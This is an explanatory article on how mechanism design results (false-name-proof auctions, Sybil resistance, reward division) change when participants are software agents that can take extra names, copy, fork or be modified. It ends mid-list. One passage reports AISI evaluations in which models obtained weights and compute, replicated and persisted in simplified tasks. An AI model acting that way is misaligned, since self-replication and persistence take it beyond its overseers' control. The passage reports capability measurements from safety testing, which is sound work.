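# Mechanism design and social computing for participants that can copy and change themselves

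## What does mechanism design assume about its participants?

Mechanism design is a branch of economics and game theory that studies how to write rules for groups of self-interested participants. The rules may govern an auction, an election, the division of a reward, or a site where buyers rate sellers. Mechanism designers start from the result they want and look for rules under which self-interested play leads to it, whereas game theorists usually start from the rules and work out how people will play. This is difficult because the participants know things the designer does not. A government selling radio licences would like each one to go to the firm that could use it best, but only the firms know what a licence is worth to them, and they have reasons to misreport it. Leonid Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson received the 2007 Nobel memorial prize in economics for laying the foundations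 of the field, whose results now shape spectrum sales and online advertising auctions.

Economists developed mechanism design with people and firms in mind. A person takes part once, under one name, and others can usually find them later to reward them or hold them responsible. But the operator of a software agent can start a second one from the same files, change either, or delete both. Whether a known result holds for such agents depends on which assumptions about participants its proof uses.

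### One server, three bidders

A *mechanism* is a set of rules that turns participants' reports or actions into an outcome and payments. A participant's *type* is what it privately knows, especially how much it values each outcome. Suppose a seller is renting out one server for a month, and three bidders, Ada, Ben and Cleo, value it at $100, $80 and $50. Those values are their types. The mechanism determines the outcome, which is who gets the server, and how much the winner pays.

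In a second-price auction, each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid their values, Ada wins, pays $80 and comes out $20 ahead. No other bid would earn her more. Write *v* for her value and *p* for the highest bid among the others. She gains *v* − *p* if she wins and nothing if she loses. Her bid affects whether she wins but not the price she pays, so she should want to win when *v* is above *p* and lose when it is below. Bidding exactly *v* does that. If she bids more than *v*, the result changes only when *p* is between *v* and her bid, and she then wins at a loss. Bidding less than *v* changes the result only when *p* is between her bid and *v*, in which case she loses an auction she would have profited from winning.

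This argument does not depend on what Ben and Cleo bid, or on what Ada believes about them. A mechanism is *strategy-proof* if, as here, reporting one's true type is best whatever the others report.

Most mechanisms are less convenient. In a first-price auction the winner pays her own bid, so nobody bids her full value. Take two bidders, each of whom knows only that the other's value lies somewhere between 0 and 100, every figure being equally likely. In equilibrium (each bidding as well as she can, given how the other bids) both bid half their value. Now let the auctioneer do the halving: the bidders report values, and the auctioneer cuts each report in half and runs the first-price auction on the halves. A bidder with value 60 who reports *r* wins with probability *r*/100 and pays *r*/2, so her expected gain is

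(*r*/100) × (60 − *r*/2),

which is largest at *r* = 60. Truth is now her best report, provided the other bidder is truthful too, and the winner and the price are the same as before.

The *revelation principle* generalizes this trick. If a mechanism reaches some result in equilibrium, the designer can reach the same result with a mechanism in which participants truthfully report their types and the rules play their equilibrium strategies for them. A designer can therefore search only among truthful mechanisms, and if none of those gives the desired result, no mechanism does. Much of what the field has proved, including nearly all of its impossibility results, relies on this principle.

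The shortcut also depends on the number of bidders. One half is the right factor for two bidders, but for *n* bidders it is (*n* − 1)/*n*, so an auctioneer who sees five registered names will multiply reports by four fifths. If three of those names are idle registrations and only two real bidders are present, the bidder with value 60 does best to report 37.5. Truthful reporting is then no longer the best strategy, even though nobody has submitted a false bid. In the second-price auction it remains the best strategy, because the price doesn't depend on *n*. (A version of the principle exists for participants who can file reports under several names.)

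### Systems that count heads

Much of this theory carries over to *social computing*. *Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing* (Chen, Ghosh et al., 2016) defines the term broadly enough to include crowdsourcing, recommendation and ranking sites, prediction markets, citizen science and wikis. People participate actively in all of them, and people and machines produce the output together.

Such systems tend to base confidence in a result, or shares of power, on the number of contributors. If four of five volunteers label a smudge in a telescope image as a galaxy, the label has some credibility because five people looked. Residents of a council district in Long Beach, California, used an online budgeting platform to decide how to spend $250,000 of infrastructure money. On such a platform, a resident with two accounts would have twice the say. Prediction markets are less exposed to duplicate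 participants, because the automated market makers that run many of them charge for trades and don't need to count traders. Traders in these markets buy and sell a security that pays, for instance, $1 if a given candidate wins, and observers read its price as the traders' collective estimate of the probability. However, the price may reflect a single trader's judgment even when it appears to combine the judgments of hundreds.

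Some theorems hold only if there are enough distinct participants. Spliddit, a fair division website that Chen and colleagues describe, has a method for dividing credit for a joint project. Each collaborator reports how credit should be divided among the others. The method is impartial, meaning that nobody's report affects her own share, and consensual, meaning that if one division agrees with all the reports, the method selects it. No method can have both properties with three collaborators, so Spliddit requires at least four. If one of three collaborators invents a fourth, they appear to meet that requirement. But the inventor can then use the fourth name to report on her own share, so the method is no longer impartial, even though the proof is correct.

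### What the proofs take for granted

Four assumptions keep coming back in this literature, often without anyone stating them.

- The set of participants is fixed. There are *n* of them before the mechanism runs and the same *n* afterwards, and the outcome does not make more.
- Each participant has one name, so counting names counts participants.
- Types do not change. Ada's $100 is a fact about Ada, which the mechanism tries to learn and has no power to alter.
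- Participants can answer for their conduct later. Someone is there to pay the bill, bear the penalty or lose the good reputation.

Economists have relaxed some of these assumptions, with models in which bidders arrive at random or their values drift over time. The drift typically comes from outside, though, and a bidder who can edit her own values is a more unusual case. The assumption about later conduct matters mostly outside the single auction, where people deal repeatedly. A rating site applies a *reputation function*, a rule that turns records of past dealings into a score for each name. The score disciplines a seller only if the seller has to keep the name. Dropping a name with a bad record and returning under a new one is called *whitewashing*.

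### Extra names, copies, forks and modification

Software agents can break these assumptions in four ways. These are easy to confuse because one operator may do all of them in an afternoon. The differences matter because a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

A *name* is an account, key or other label under which someone takes part. A *principal* is the person, firm or agent whose interests a participant serves. In a *Sybil attack*, a principal takes part under several names in order to gain from appearing to be several participants. This breaks the assumption that each participant has one name, but there is still one decision-maker with one set of values and one budget. A mechanism is *Sybil-proof* if no participant gains by using more than one name. Papers on auctions and voting usually use the term *false-name-proof*, which also requires the mechanism to be strategy-proof. In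 the server auction, Ada has nothing to gain from a second name, since another bid can only raise the price she pays. The seller can gain from an extra name. If he registers as a bidder and bids $99, Ada pays $99 instead of $80.

A *copy* is a second running agent with the same code, weights (the numbers a model acquires in training) and memory as the first at the moment of copying. Ten copies can do the work of ten agents, unlike one agent using ten names. Participants can multiply without breaking a rule of one name per running agent, because each copy can have exactly one name. But copying breaks the assumption that the set of participants is fixed, and the mechanism itself can make this happen. Whoever wins the server can run another copy on it, and that copy can take part in next month's auction.

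Copies also share what they know, which is a problem for any result that assumes independent types. Suppose the two bidders in the first-price example are copies that serve rival principals and have the same value of 60. Each knows the other's value. Bidding half that value is no longer sensible, because a rival who follows the old formula will bid 30, and a bid of 31 beats it. In the second-price auction, a truthful report is still best for each copy considered individually because, as explained above, that result doesn't depend on beliefs about the other bidders.

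If somebody then changes one of the copies, or its memory fills with different experiences, it becomes a *fork*. Two forks share the history from before they diverged, so both can truthfully claim the same record of honest dealing. If one of them cheats a customer, it is unclear which should carry the bad mark afterwards. Forking adds participants, as copying does, but it does the most damage to the assumption that participants will answer for their conduct later, because that assumption requires each history to belong to one participant.

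Modification under an unchanged name is the hardest of these to notice, because the number of participants stays the same, each has one name, and a search for duplicates would find nothing. The agent's *configuration* changes, meaning everything that determines how it behaves: model weights, instructions, memory, tools and surrounding code. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, divides an agent built on a language model into the model, a harness that runs its loop of planning, acting and observing, and a scaffold that supplies tools and memory. An operator can replace any of these while the account stays open. So types are no longer stable, and an old record may describe an agent that no longer exists. Deletion is the limiting case, because it leaves only the principal to penalise, and the principal may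 be unknown.

Names and copies also differ in cost. A new name costs almost nothing, because it takes only a form or a new cryptographic key. A running copy uses memory and processors, which somebody has to pay for as long as it runs. A principal can therefore have a practically unlimited number of names, but only as many copies running at once as someone will pay for.

### Can anyone count participants without a registrar?

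If names are free and computing is not, a system could require proof that each name has its own machine. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), the standard treatment of this idea, asks whether a computer on a network can tell that two others are distinct when it knows them only through their messages. The question mattered to peer-to-peer systems, which keep copies of a file on several supposedly separate machines to protect against a faulty or hostile one. If one machine holds all the copies under different names, that protection is lost.

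His model favors the defenders. Every message arrives within a bounded time, nobody can jam the network, and attackers cannot break the cryptography. A name can be a digest of a public key, which makes it lasting and impossible to forge. None of this stops a machine from making more keys, and therefore more names. Without a trusted agency, a computer can only test each newcomer itself or accept newcomers that others vouch for.

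A test has to demand something that one machine could not do alone. Douceur considers tests that rely on a machine's limited communication, storage or computation, such as a puzzle that takes many steps to solve and one to check. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest legitimate machine can still answer for ρ names, rounded down. The test therefore caps the number of false names without eliminating them, and the cap is loose when some machines are much stronger than others. All the names must also be tested at the same moment, because otherwise the attacker can solve the puzzles one after another and collect as many names as it likes. Storage is a partial exception, since a challenger can keep asking for new excerpts of data it assigned to each name, but then the test takes up most of everyone's disk space.

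Vouching also has weaknesses. Suppose a computer accepts any name that *q* accepted names vouch for. If there are at least *q* attackers, or if they have enough computing power to pass for that many, they can vouch for an unlimited number of fake names. If the honest machines run their tests at different times, even the weakest attacker can show a different name to each group of *q* testers. With 1,000 honest machines and *q* set at 50, that attacker can get 20 names accepted. A system designed to withstand one faulty name in three would then withstand only one faulty machine in sixty.

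A network could do without a central authority only under a short set of conditions. All participants must have nearly identical resources. They must validate all names at the same time, coordinating across the whole system. If vouching is allowed, the number of vouchers required must exceed the number of faulty participants in the entire system. Douceur concluded that in a large distributed system nobody could justify assuming these conditions or bring them about in practice. The proofs are nearly trivial, as he said, but the argument is strong because the defenders fail even in a model that gives them a lot of help.

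Douceur's result does not show that Sybil attacks succeed everywhere, because his model leaves out direct physical links and deliberately excludes any authority certifying that each machine has only one name. Some of the systems he reviewed relied on such an authority implicitly. Those that named machines partly by internet address relied on the body that allocates addresses, and those that used keys built into hardware relied on the manufacturer. He warned that this reliance is fragile, because a change to the address system made for unrelated reasons could undo the protection. Legal proposals for identifying agents would in effect set up such an authority.

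*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, a later review, describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate the attack. About half of the papers it covers either recommend certification or state the problem without offering a solution. But certification works only if the authority gives each participant exactly one name, and the survey notes that Douceur had no method for ensuring this.

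Douceur's puzzles distinguish machines but not the interests behind them, which leaves a further gap for mechanism design. A principal who rents fifty servers and runs a copy on each can pass fifty tests without trickery, because in Douceur's sense there are fifty entities. An auctioneer or returning officer who wants to count separate interests would then count fifty instead of one, and better certificates for machines would not correct the error.

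How much this matters depends on who, if anyone, governs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A single organisation can check how many agents it is running, and a group with agreed rules can appoint a registrar. Douceur's argument applies fully to open environments, where Reid and colleagues also place population-wide failures. They name replicating agent populations as one of the dangers.

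### The evidence so far

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that attracted wide attention in early 2026, provides an unusually clear count of agents per owner. Its members post, comment, vote and build reputation scores. Researchers at the security company Wiz saw its database at the end of January, and Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* compares the advertised 1.5 million registered agents with roughly 17,000 human owners, an average of about 88 agents each. The platform had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI system or a person with a script.

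These figures count names, not running agents, so they are evidence about extra names much more than about copies. The average of 88 could also come from a few owners with very many agents and thousands with only one. No one established that the 17,000 owner accounts belonged to 17,000 different people, so a vote on Moltbook with one ballot per agent could have represented any number of principals up to about 17,000. Wiz attributed the missing checks to the youth of the field, which seems fair, but the site had votes and reputation scores before it had a way to tell whose they were.

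An operator can start ten copies of an agent without the agent needing any special ability. An agent would need more skills to make and maintain copies without an operator's help, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured some of them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers 11 test tasks drawn from obtaining model weights, obtaining computing power, replicating onto it and persisting there. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves and keep their access.

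The tasks were simplified and run in controlled settings. A real attempt would require completing a chain of such steps without detection, and AISI does not claim that a model able to do each step could complete the sequence. It judged the models of that time unlikely to succeed in real conditions and had no evidence of any model trying spontaneously. The report covers only models released by October 2025, so the percentages are a floor for what later models can do on the same tasks and give little indication of how well the best current models would do. The wider benchmark also includes passing the identity checks that financial firms run on new customers. Douceur's registrar, an authority that issues one name per customer, depends on checks of that sort.

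Modification is already routine, and AI systems now do a good part of it. AISI's *Technical primer* of November 2026 describes agents at AI companies that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and run experiments to develop the next generation of models, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work in 26% of the company's research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. These figures come from a letter by AISI's leadership to the British prime minister, as reported by the business outlet Inc. Russia. Anthropic had recorded no fully autonomous development of a new model, and many of the letter's statistics rely on the developers' own assessments.

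An outside estimate supports this. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi reports that METR, an independent organisation that measures AI capabilities, investigated Anthropic and found that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration.

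In all of these cases, a model helps people build its successor rather than rewriting itself between two bids. But the assumption of stable types can still fail when an operator moves an existing account to the newer model. The move changes what the agent can do and how it will behave, while the account keeps its name, score and history.

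## Which auctions hold up when one bidder can appear as many?

A second name didn't help Ada when the seller had one server, but it can help when two are for sale, because some bidders want both, and two small bids may then succeed where one large bid fails.

The standard rule for selling several items together is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction. Bidders state a value for each combination of items they want, and the auctioneer picks the allocation with the highest total stated value. Each winner pays the loss she causes the others, which is the highest total they could have had without her minus the total they get with her there. With one item, this is the second-price auction. Ada pays $80 because Ben, who values the server at $80, would have won it without her. If each bidder has only one name, VCG is strategy-proof and *efficient*, meaning that the items go where they produce the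 most value in total.

Suppose Ada values two servers together at $10, Ben values the pair at $8, and neither has any use for a single server. If both bid truthfully, Ada wins and pays $8. Now suppose Ben registers under two names and bids $10 for the first server under one name and $10 for the second under the other. Together these bids beat Ada's $10, so each name wins a server. The auction charges each name the amount by which its presence reduces the value everyone else gets, as measured by their bids. Without the first name, everyone else would get $10, either through Ada or through Ben's other name. With it, they still get $10, all through the other name, so the first name pays nothing. The second name pays nothing for the same reason. Ben gets both servers free, the seller's revenue falls from $8 to zero, and the servers go to the bidder who values them less.

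Ada could also use the trick, without bidding more in total than the pair is worth to her. Under one name she pays $8. Under two names that each bid $5 for one server, each name pays $8 − $5 = $3, or $6 in all. The servers still go to the bidder who values them most, and only the seller is worse off, by $2. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz, 2019) uses this example with values a tenth of the size.

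Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, worked out when VCG is safe. Write U for the highest total value the items can produce for a group of bidders, and Y for the attacker's rivals. If names 1 and 2 belong to one bidder, splitting her bid between them saves her

U(Y, 1, 2) + U(Y) − U(Y, 1) − U(Y, 2).

Ben saves 20 + 10 − 10 − 10 = $10, which is what he would have paid if he had bid $20 for the pair under a single name. The saving cannot be positive if U is concave over bidders, meaning that a newcomer adds less to the total the more bidders are already there. Here U is not concave, because Ben's first name adds nothing to Ada's $10 and his second adds $10.

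Concavity holds when the items are *gross substitutes*, meaning that if some prices rise, no bidder drops an item whose price stayed the same. Identical items qualify if each additional one is worth no more than the one before. An operator who runs one copy of an agent per server, and earns no more from the tenth copy than from the first, meets this condition. A model too large for one server needs several at once, and that kind of demand makes false names profitable. The bids must meet the condition as well as the true values, since one bidder's false claim to need a pair can make it profitable for another bidder to use false names. An auctioneer could refuse bids on pairs, but that would turn away bidders who really need them.

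### The price of safety

Yokoo and colleagues proved that no change to VCG's payment rule can make it false-name-proof while leaving the allocation alone. Their theorem covers auctions of two or more items in which bidders may value combinations in any way, care only about what they themselves get and pay, and know their own values privately. A bidder can invent names but cannot pose as a real rival, and the auctioneer does not know who owns which name. In this setting, no false-name-proof auction is always efficient. False-name-proofness here also requires that a truthful bidder never end up worse off than if she had stayed away.

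The proof goes through three situations.

Ada wants only the first server and values it at $10. Cleo wants only the second and also values it at $10, while Ben wants both and values the pair at $12. An efficient auction must choose Ada and Cleo. It would still choose them if Ada bid just over $2, because her bid and Cleo's would still total more than Ben's $12. The auction must not charge Ada more than she bids, so if she had to pay more when she bid $10, she would bid just over $2 instead. To keep her bidding honestly, the auction can therefore charge her about $2 at most, and the same is true for Cleo.

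Next, Cleo leaves, and Ada values each server at $10. The auction is efficient, so it gives her both. She could also have got both for about $4 in total by entering once as herself and once as a made-up Cleo. Since the auction is false-name-proof, it cannot charge her more than that when she bids under one name.

Finally, suppose Ada values each server at only $5. The efficient outcome is now for Ben to get both, since he values the pair at $12 and she values it at $10. But if she lies and claims $10 for each, she gets both for $4 and comes out $6 ahead, so the auction is not strategy-proof.

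In *Worst-case efficiency ratio in false-name-proof combinatorial auction mechanisms*, Iwasaki, Conitzer and colleagues (2010) divided the total value an auction achieves by the best possible total, and looked for the set of bids that makes this ratio smallest. With *m* different items, no false-name-proof auction can guarantee more than 2/(*m* + 1) of the best total, which is two thirds for two items and 18% for ten.

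In the bad case for ten items, one bidder offers $100 for everything, a second offers just under $100 for one item, and nine more each offer just under $50 for a different one of the rest. The best total is nearly $550, but a false-name-proof auction has to give everything to the first bidder, for a total of $100. If one of the $50 bidders won instead, then two bidders who each offered just under $100 for a different item, against the first, would both have to win and pay just under $50, because otherwise they would gain by lowering their bids. The second bidder is supposed to lose when he is the first bidder's only rival, but he could then invent a partner, win two items for slightly less than the one he wants is worth to him, and throw the other away.

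The bound applies to auctions that use no randomness and treat all bidders alike and all items alike. It also requires that a bidder who is winning everything still wins everything if the seller adds an item that only she wants. Iwasaki and colleagues consider this condition mild and hoped to remove it.

The simplest safe auction sells all the items as one lot in a second-price auction, which Iwasaki and colleagues call the Set mechanism. False names don't help because there is only one lot to win, but bidders who want different items can't split them. If Ada and Cleo each bid $10 for one server and Ben bids $12 for the pair, Ben gets both, and the total value is $12 instead of $20. With *m* items, the Set mechanism guarantees only 1/*m* of the best possible total value. Iwasaki and colleagues designed another mechanism that guarantees 2/(*m* + 1), but it is safe only if every bidder is single-minded,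 meaning that each wants only one particular combination of items.

These guarantees are for the worst set of bids, and an auction with a poor guarantee can still do well on ordinary bids. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2000) simulated their false-name-proof Leveled Division Set (LDS) protocol in *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids*, and it achieved more total value than selling everything as one lot.

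### One item leaves one rule

Bundling turns the problem into the sale of a single good, which the seller may not want to auction. Concert organisers often sell tickets below the market price so that fans with less money have a chance, and middlemen use several names to get around the limit on tickets per buyer. Blockchain designers want to spread the right to add the next block of transactions among many participants, so they prefer to assign it by lottery rather than sell it to the richest.

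In *On Sybil-Proof Mechanisms*, Pan, Mazorra and colleagues (2024) asked which rules such sellers can still use. Their setting is *single-parameter*, meaning that one number describes each bidder, namely how much she values the whole good. A rule assigns each name a payment and either a share of the good or a chance of winning it. A bidder's gain is her value times her share, minus what she pays. The paper requires a rule to meet four conditions.

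- The rule is non-wasteful: the shares always add up to one, so the seller never keeps any of the good.
- It is symmetric. If two names swap bids, they swap results.
- It is incentive-compatible, which here means strategy-proof for bidders with one name each.
- It is Sybil-proof, in a weak sense. A bidder who bids truthfully under her own name cannot gain by adding one more name, whatever that name bids.

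The first three conditions allow many rules, from a free lottery with equal chances to an auction. Adding the fourth leaves only the second-price auction with ties broken evenly. A free lottery between two people fails the fourth condition because a player who enters under a second name raises their chance of winning from one half to two thirds.

Lotteries that favour high bidders without always choosing the highest take longer to rule out. Suppose one bidder has value *u* and the other *n* − 1 bidders all have a lower value *v*. If she adds a name that bids *v*, the name gets an equal share of whatever chance the rule leaves to low bidders, and she gains at least *u* − *v* per unit of that chance. To remove the temptation, the rule must let her gain more when she bids under only one name. The extra gain needed at each crowd size is proportional to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. That sum grows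 without limit, so her gain would have to be infinite unless the chance left to low bidders shrinks toward zero as the crowd grows. In a large enough crowd, she therefore wins almost surely and gains about *u* − *v* or more. Because adding names must never help her, she must also gain at least *u* − *v* against a single rival.

The second-price auction gives her exactly that. If the rival's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *u*, she gains *u*/2 on average under every two-bidder rule that satisfies the first three conditions, and *u*/2 is also the average of *u* − *v*. Her gain must therefore equal *u* − *v* essentially everywhere, so the highest bidder always wins. The result extends to more bidders by induction.

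Pan and colleagues give a revelation principle for Sybils, the extra names a participant can create. If a symmetric mechanism reaches some goal because every participant has a best strategy, even one that involves several names, then an incentive-compatible, Sybil-proof mechanism reaches the same goal from one truthful report per participant. Tolerating Sybils in such a mechanism therefore doesn't let a designer reach any goal that Sybil-proof mechanisms cannot. Yokoo and colleagues had pointed out that a participant's private information includes how many names she holds, so in a fully direct mechanism she would have to report that number too. The designer can leave it out of the report when the intended outcome does not depend on it.

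Other mechanisms become possible when one of the theorem's conditions is dropped. A seller willing to sometimes leave the good unsold can use a second-price auction with a fixed minimum price, or a more unusual rule that Pan and colleagues construct, in which each additional name halves the chance that anyone gets the good. Bitcoin's lottery, where the chance of adding a block is proportional to computing work, gives up incentive compatibility instead, because how much work is worth doing depends on how much the others do.

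A third approach is to require only that a bidder expect no gain from using extra names, given her beliefs about the other bidders. One such rule holds a free lottery when there are two names and a second-price auction when there are more. Suppose there are two bidders, whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The lottery is worth *v*/2 to a bidder with value *v*. If she adds a name that bids zero, she turns it into an auction worth *v*²/2 to her, which is never more. But she may gain from adding a name if she knows her rival's value. If her value is 0.8 and she knows her rival's is 0.1, she prefers the auction, which gives her 0.7 instead of 0.4. An agent that can study a copy of its rival may know the rival's value.

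The result also fails when several identical items are for sale and each bidder wants only one, such as space for a single transaction in a block with limited room. For this case, Pan and colleagues found a Sybil-proof rule that sometimes draws lots among the top *m* + 1 bidders for *m* items. This exception easily breaks down for servers, because a principal who can run another copy on a second server wants more than one.

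### Winners who never pay

The results above assume that a bidder pays for everything her names win. *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (Guo and Conitzer, 2012) lets her abandon some of those names after seeing the result. Suppose that in a VCG auction one bidder offers $4 for two servers together, another offers $2 for the second server, and Cleo values the first at $1. The $4 bid beats the other two combined, and no set of false names helps Cleo if she has to pay all their bills. So she bids $1 for the first server under one name and $4 for the second under another. Both names win, and the first owes nothing. She abandons the second without paying its bill. Cleo gets the first server for free, and the second goes to nobody, although another bidder wanted it.

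To be safe against this, an auction must be false-name-proof and must also never make a truthful bidder better off because another bidder has joined. Selling everything as one lot meets the second requirement. The LDS protocol does not, and VCG does so essentially only when the items are substitutes. Under the condition that Iwasaki and colleagues used, adding the second requirement lowers the best possible guarantee from 2/(*m* + 1) to 1/*m*. Selling everything as one lot already achieves 1/*m*, so no auction that meets both requirements has a better worst-case guarantee.

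Guo and Conitzer doubt that deposits are a good remedy for bidders who withdraw after winning, because a small deposit may not deter anyone and a large one excludes people who could raise the money only once they had won. Rerunning the auction without the defaulter can leave honest winners worse off, and the items may have lost their value by then. It can also help an attacker who enters many bids, learns from the first result what the others offered, and withdraws all but the most profitable one. Withdrawals have occurred in American spectrum auctions even though the bidders were identifiable companies, and an operator who can delete the agent that placed a bid has less to fear from a lawsuit.

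### What an attacker has to know

The impossibility theorem and the efficiency bound require truthful bidding to be best against every possible set of rival bids. Real attackers must choose before seeing those bids, and splitting can backfire. Ada saved $2 by bidding under two names against Ben, who wanted both servers for $8. Against a rival who wants just one server, for $4, she would pay $4 under one name and $8 under two, because each name is charged separately for keeping the rival from winning a server. If she knows that the rival values a server at $4, but not whether he wants one or two, splitting saves her money on average only when the chance that he wants one is below a third.

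Gafni and colleagues generalized this in an analysis of VCG with two identical items. Each bidder wants one item with probability *q* and otherwise needs both, and the value per item comes from a distribution that everyone knows. They ask when truthful bidding under one name is an equilibrium, meaning that no bidder expects to gain by splitting if the others are honest. Such an equilibrium is efficient, because VCG is efficient when everyone is truthful. With two bidders, it exists whenever *q* is at least 2/3, whatever the distribution of values. If all of a bidder's rivals want only one item, splitting is never profitable for that bidder, however many rivals there are.

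With three or more bidders, no threshold below 1 works for every distribution. For several common distributions, however, Gafni and colleagues computed thresholds well below 1, and they do not take the general result to mean that truthful equilibria are rare. The thresholds they computed rose with the number of bidders, although one would expect false names to matter less with more bidders, because a bidder's own names then have less influence on each other's prices.

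Gafni and Tennenholtz (2022), in *Optimal Mechanism Design for Agents with DSL Strategies*, use no probabilities and assume very cautious bidders. To compare two ways of bidding, such a bidder ignores every situation in which both give the same result, then avoids the one with the lower worst outcome in the remaining situations. If all bidders are like this and bids come in small fixed steps, VCG is efficient for any kind of values, even with false names. A cautious bidder would never risk Ben's attack, for example, in which his names bid $10 each for servers that are worth $8 to him as a pair. If Cleo had bid $9 for the first server, Ben would still have won both, but one of his names would have owed $9, more than the pair is worth to him.

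Both replies make sense for people bidding against strangers, and they rescue VCG from the charge that it is useless online. They are weaker for software. The first needs bidders who cannot guess each other's values, and copies and forks of the same agent often can. The second needs bidders who forgo a likely profit to avoid a remote loss, and an operator who wants the highest expected profit will not build an agent that way. (Being Sybil-proof is also no protection against bidding rings, in which separate bidders coordinate.)

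### When the auctioneer is buying

Extra names lower what winners pay when the auctioneer is selling, and raise what the auctioneer pays when she is buying. *False-name-proof Mechanisms for Hiring a Team* (Iwasaki, Kempe and colleagues, 2011) studies a buyer who needs a set of parts that work together, such as a chain of links that carries data across a network.

Suppose a direct link costs its owner $1 to provide, and the only other route costs $10. VCG pays each winner the most he could have asked without losing the job, so the owner receives $10. If he presents his link as a chain of two, each with its own owner and a cost of 50 cents, each supposed owner receives $9.50, and he collects $19. Ten imaginary links at 10 cents each would bring him $91. The buyer cannot tell that the links don't exist, because she does not know the network.

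Iwasaki and colleagues propose a remedy that penalises long chains. Their mechanism doubles a team's total bid once for each member after the first, then picks the team with the lowest figure. If the owner presents his chain as two links, he now earns $4.50 per link, or $9 in all, less than the $10 he gets by being honest. Longer chains earn him even less.

This penalty also applies to real teams. Suppose five honest firms together offer a route for 20 cents each, $1 in total, and a single competing firm needs $10. The penalty raises the team's figure to $1 × 16 = $16, so the buyer hires the single firm and pays it $16 for a job the team would have done for $1. In the worst case, the overpayment, relative to a benchmark based on the second-cheapest offer, grows like 2 to the power of the number of parts on offer. Iwasaki and colleagues proved that every false-name-proof mechanism for this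 problem has a worst case of that order.

Even this mechanism protects only against an owner who pretends that one part is several. An owner with parts in different places can also hide that the parts belong to the same owner. For that case, Iwasaki and colleagues offer a mechanism in which the buyer sets a spending limit in advance. The buyer never pays more than the limit, but sometimes buys nothing.

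### Exchanges and the cost of a name

Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2005) designed an auction for markets with both buyers and sellers. It uses a threshold price to control how many trades take place and at what prices, and bidding truthfully remains the best strategy even when participants can use false names. Nag (2025), in *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges*, studies a harder case, in which participants trade bundles of goods without money.

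The mechanism he analyses, BRACE (budget-relaxed approximate competitive equilibrium), computes artificial prices from everyone's reports and lets each name "buy" the best bundle that its own goods can pay for, with a little random slack in the budgets. A name can sometimes gain by lying, but in large markets BRACE guarantees that the most it can gain shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of names, because one report hardly moves the prices.

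That guarantee applies to names, not to the principals behind them. A principal who owns good A, and would accept A alone or A together with B, can enter under two names, one asking for A and the other for B. This raises the measured demand for B although nobody's preferences have changed. Nag shows that principals have nothing substantial to gain from manipulation in a large market if the largest share of names controlled by any one principal shrinks towards zero. If a principal instead keeps a fixed share, say a tenth of all names, however large the market becomes, and her reports move prices in her favour, her gain from manipulation does not shrink to zero. Fairness is also limited to names, since BRACE can leave no name with a justified complaint about another's bundle while the principals behind the names still have plenty to complain about.

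Nag also calculates how expensive names must be to deter manipulation. It is enough that holding *k* of the *n* names costs at least

*k* · *K* · *n*^(−1/2 + ε) + *S* · *k*/*n*.

The first term covers what the *k* names could gain by lying separately, where ε is a small positive number and *K* is a constant that depends on it. The second term covers what they gain by moving prices together, and *S* measures how strongly prices respond to reports and how strongly a principal's welfare responds to prices. The necessary charge per name falls as the market grows. With a hundred times as many names, the first term is about a tenth as large and the second a hundredth as large. Honest participants pay for one name each, but an attacker who wants to keep a tenth of all names pays more in total as the market grows, roughly in proportion to the square root of *n*, because she needs more names.

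An exchange could charge a fee set this way only if it roughly knew *K* and *S*, and Nag gives no estimates of them for a real market. His bounds also assume that prices are unique and respond smoothly to small changes in the reports, but BRACE's design does not guarantee this. The formula gives no guarantee where a few extra names can make prices jump, and Nag does not establish how often this happens in large markets.

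## How can rewards be divided so that splitting gains nothing?

If five participants share a reward equally, each gets 20%. If one of them registers a second name, she holds two of six shares, or 33%, and with ten names she would hold 71%. Blockchain platforms tend to hand out rewards per account to attract users. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues, 2025) describes "airdrop farmers" who collect these rewards under many names and try to keep anyone from linking the names. Some of the rewards are tokens that carry votes on the platform's direction, so a farmer can gain influence as well as money.

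### Paying for measured work

The obvious repair is to pay for what participants contribute. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo lend machines to a computing job that pays $90. Ada and Ben supply four machines each, and Cleo supplies one. The *proportional rule* gives a participant who contributes *h*ᵢ the share

*h*ᵢ / (*h*₁ + … + *h*ₙ),

so Ada and Ben get $40 each and Cleo gets $10. If Ada registers each machine under its own name, her four names collect $10 each, which is still $40. If Ben and Cleo pose as one participant with five machines, they get the $50 they would have had anyway.

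Rules that shift these shares toward small or large contributors encourage participants to split or merge. To help small contributors, the organiser might divide the money in proportion to the square roots of the contributions, which gives Ada and Ben $36 each and Cleo $18. Ada can then raise her total to $51 by registering four names with one machine each. Using squares instead removes the reason to split, but it pays Cleo less than $3 and rewards merging, since Ben and Cleo would together get $46 as two participants and $55 as one.

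Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden proved in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (2019) that the proportional rule is the only one that avoids both problems. They studied Bitcoin, whose *miners* compete to add blocks of transactions by guessing solutions to a puzzle. A miner's *hash rate* is the number of guesses she makes per second. A reward rule uses everyone's hash rate to set each miner's expected reward, which is never negative. They required the rule to have four properties.

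- Symmetry: rewards depend on hash rates and not on who the miners are.
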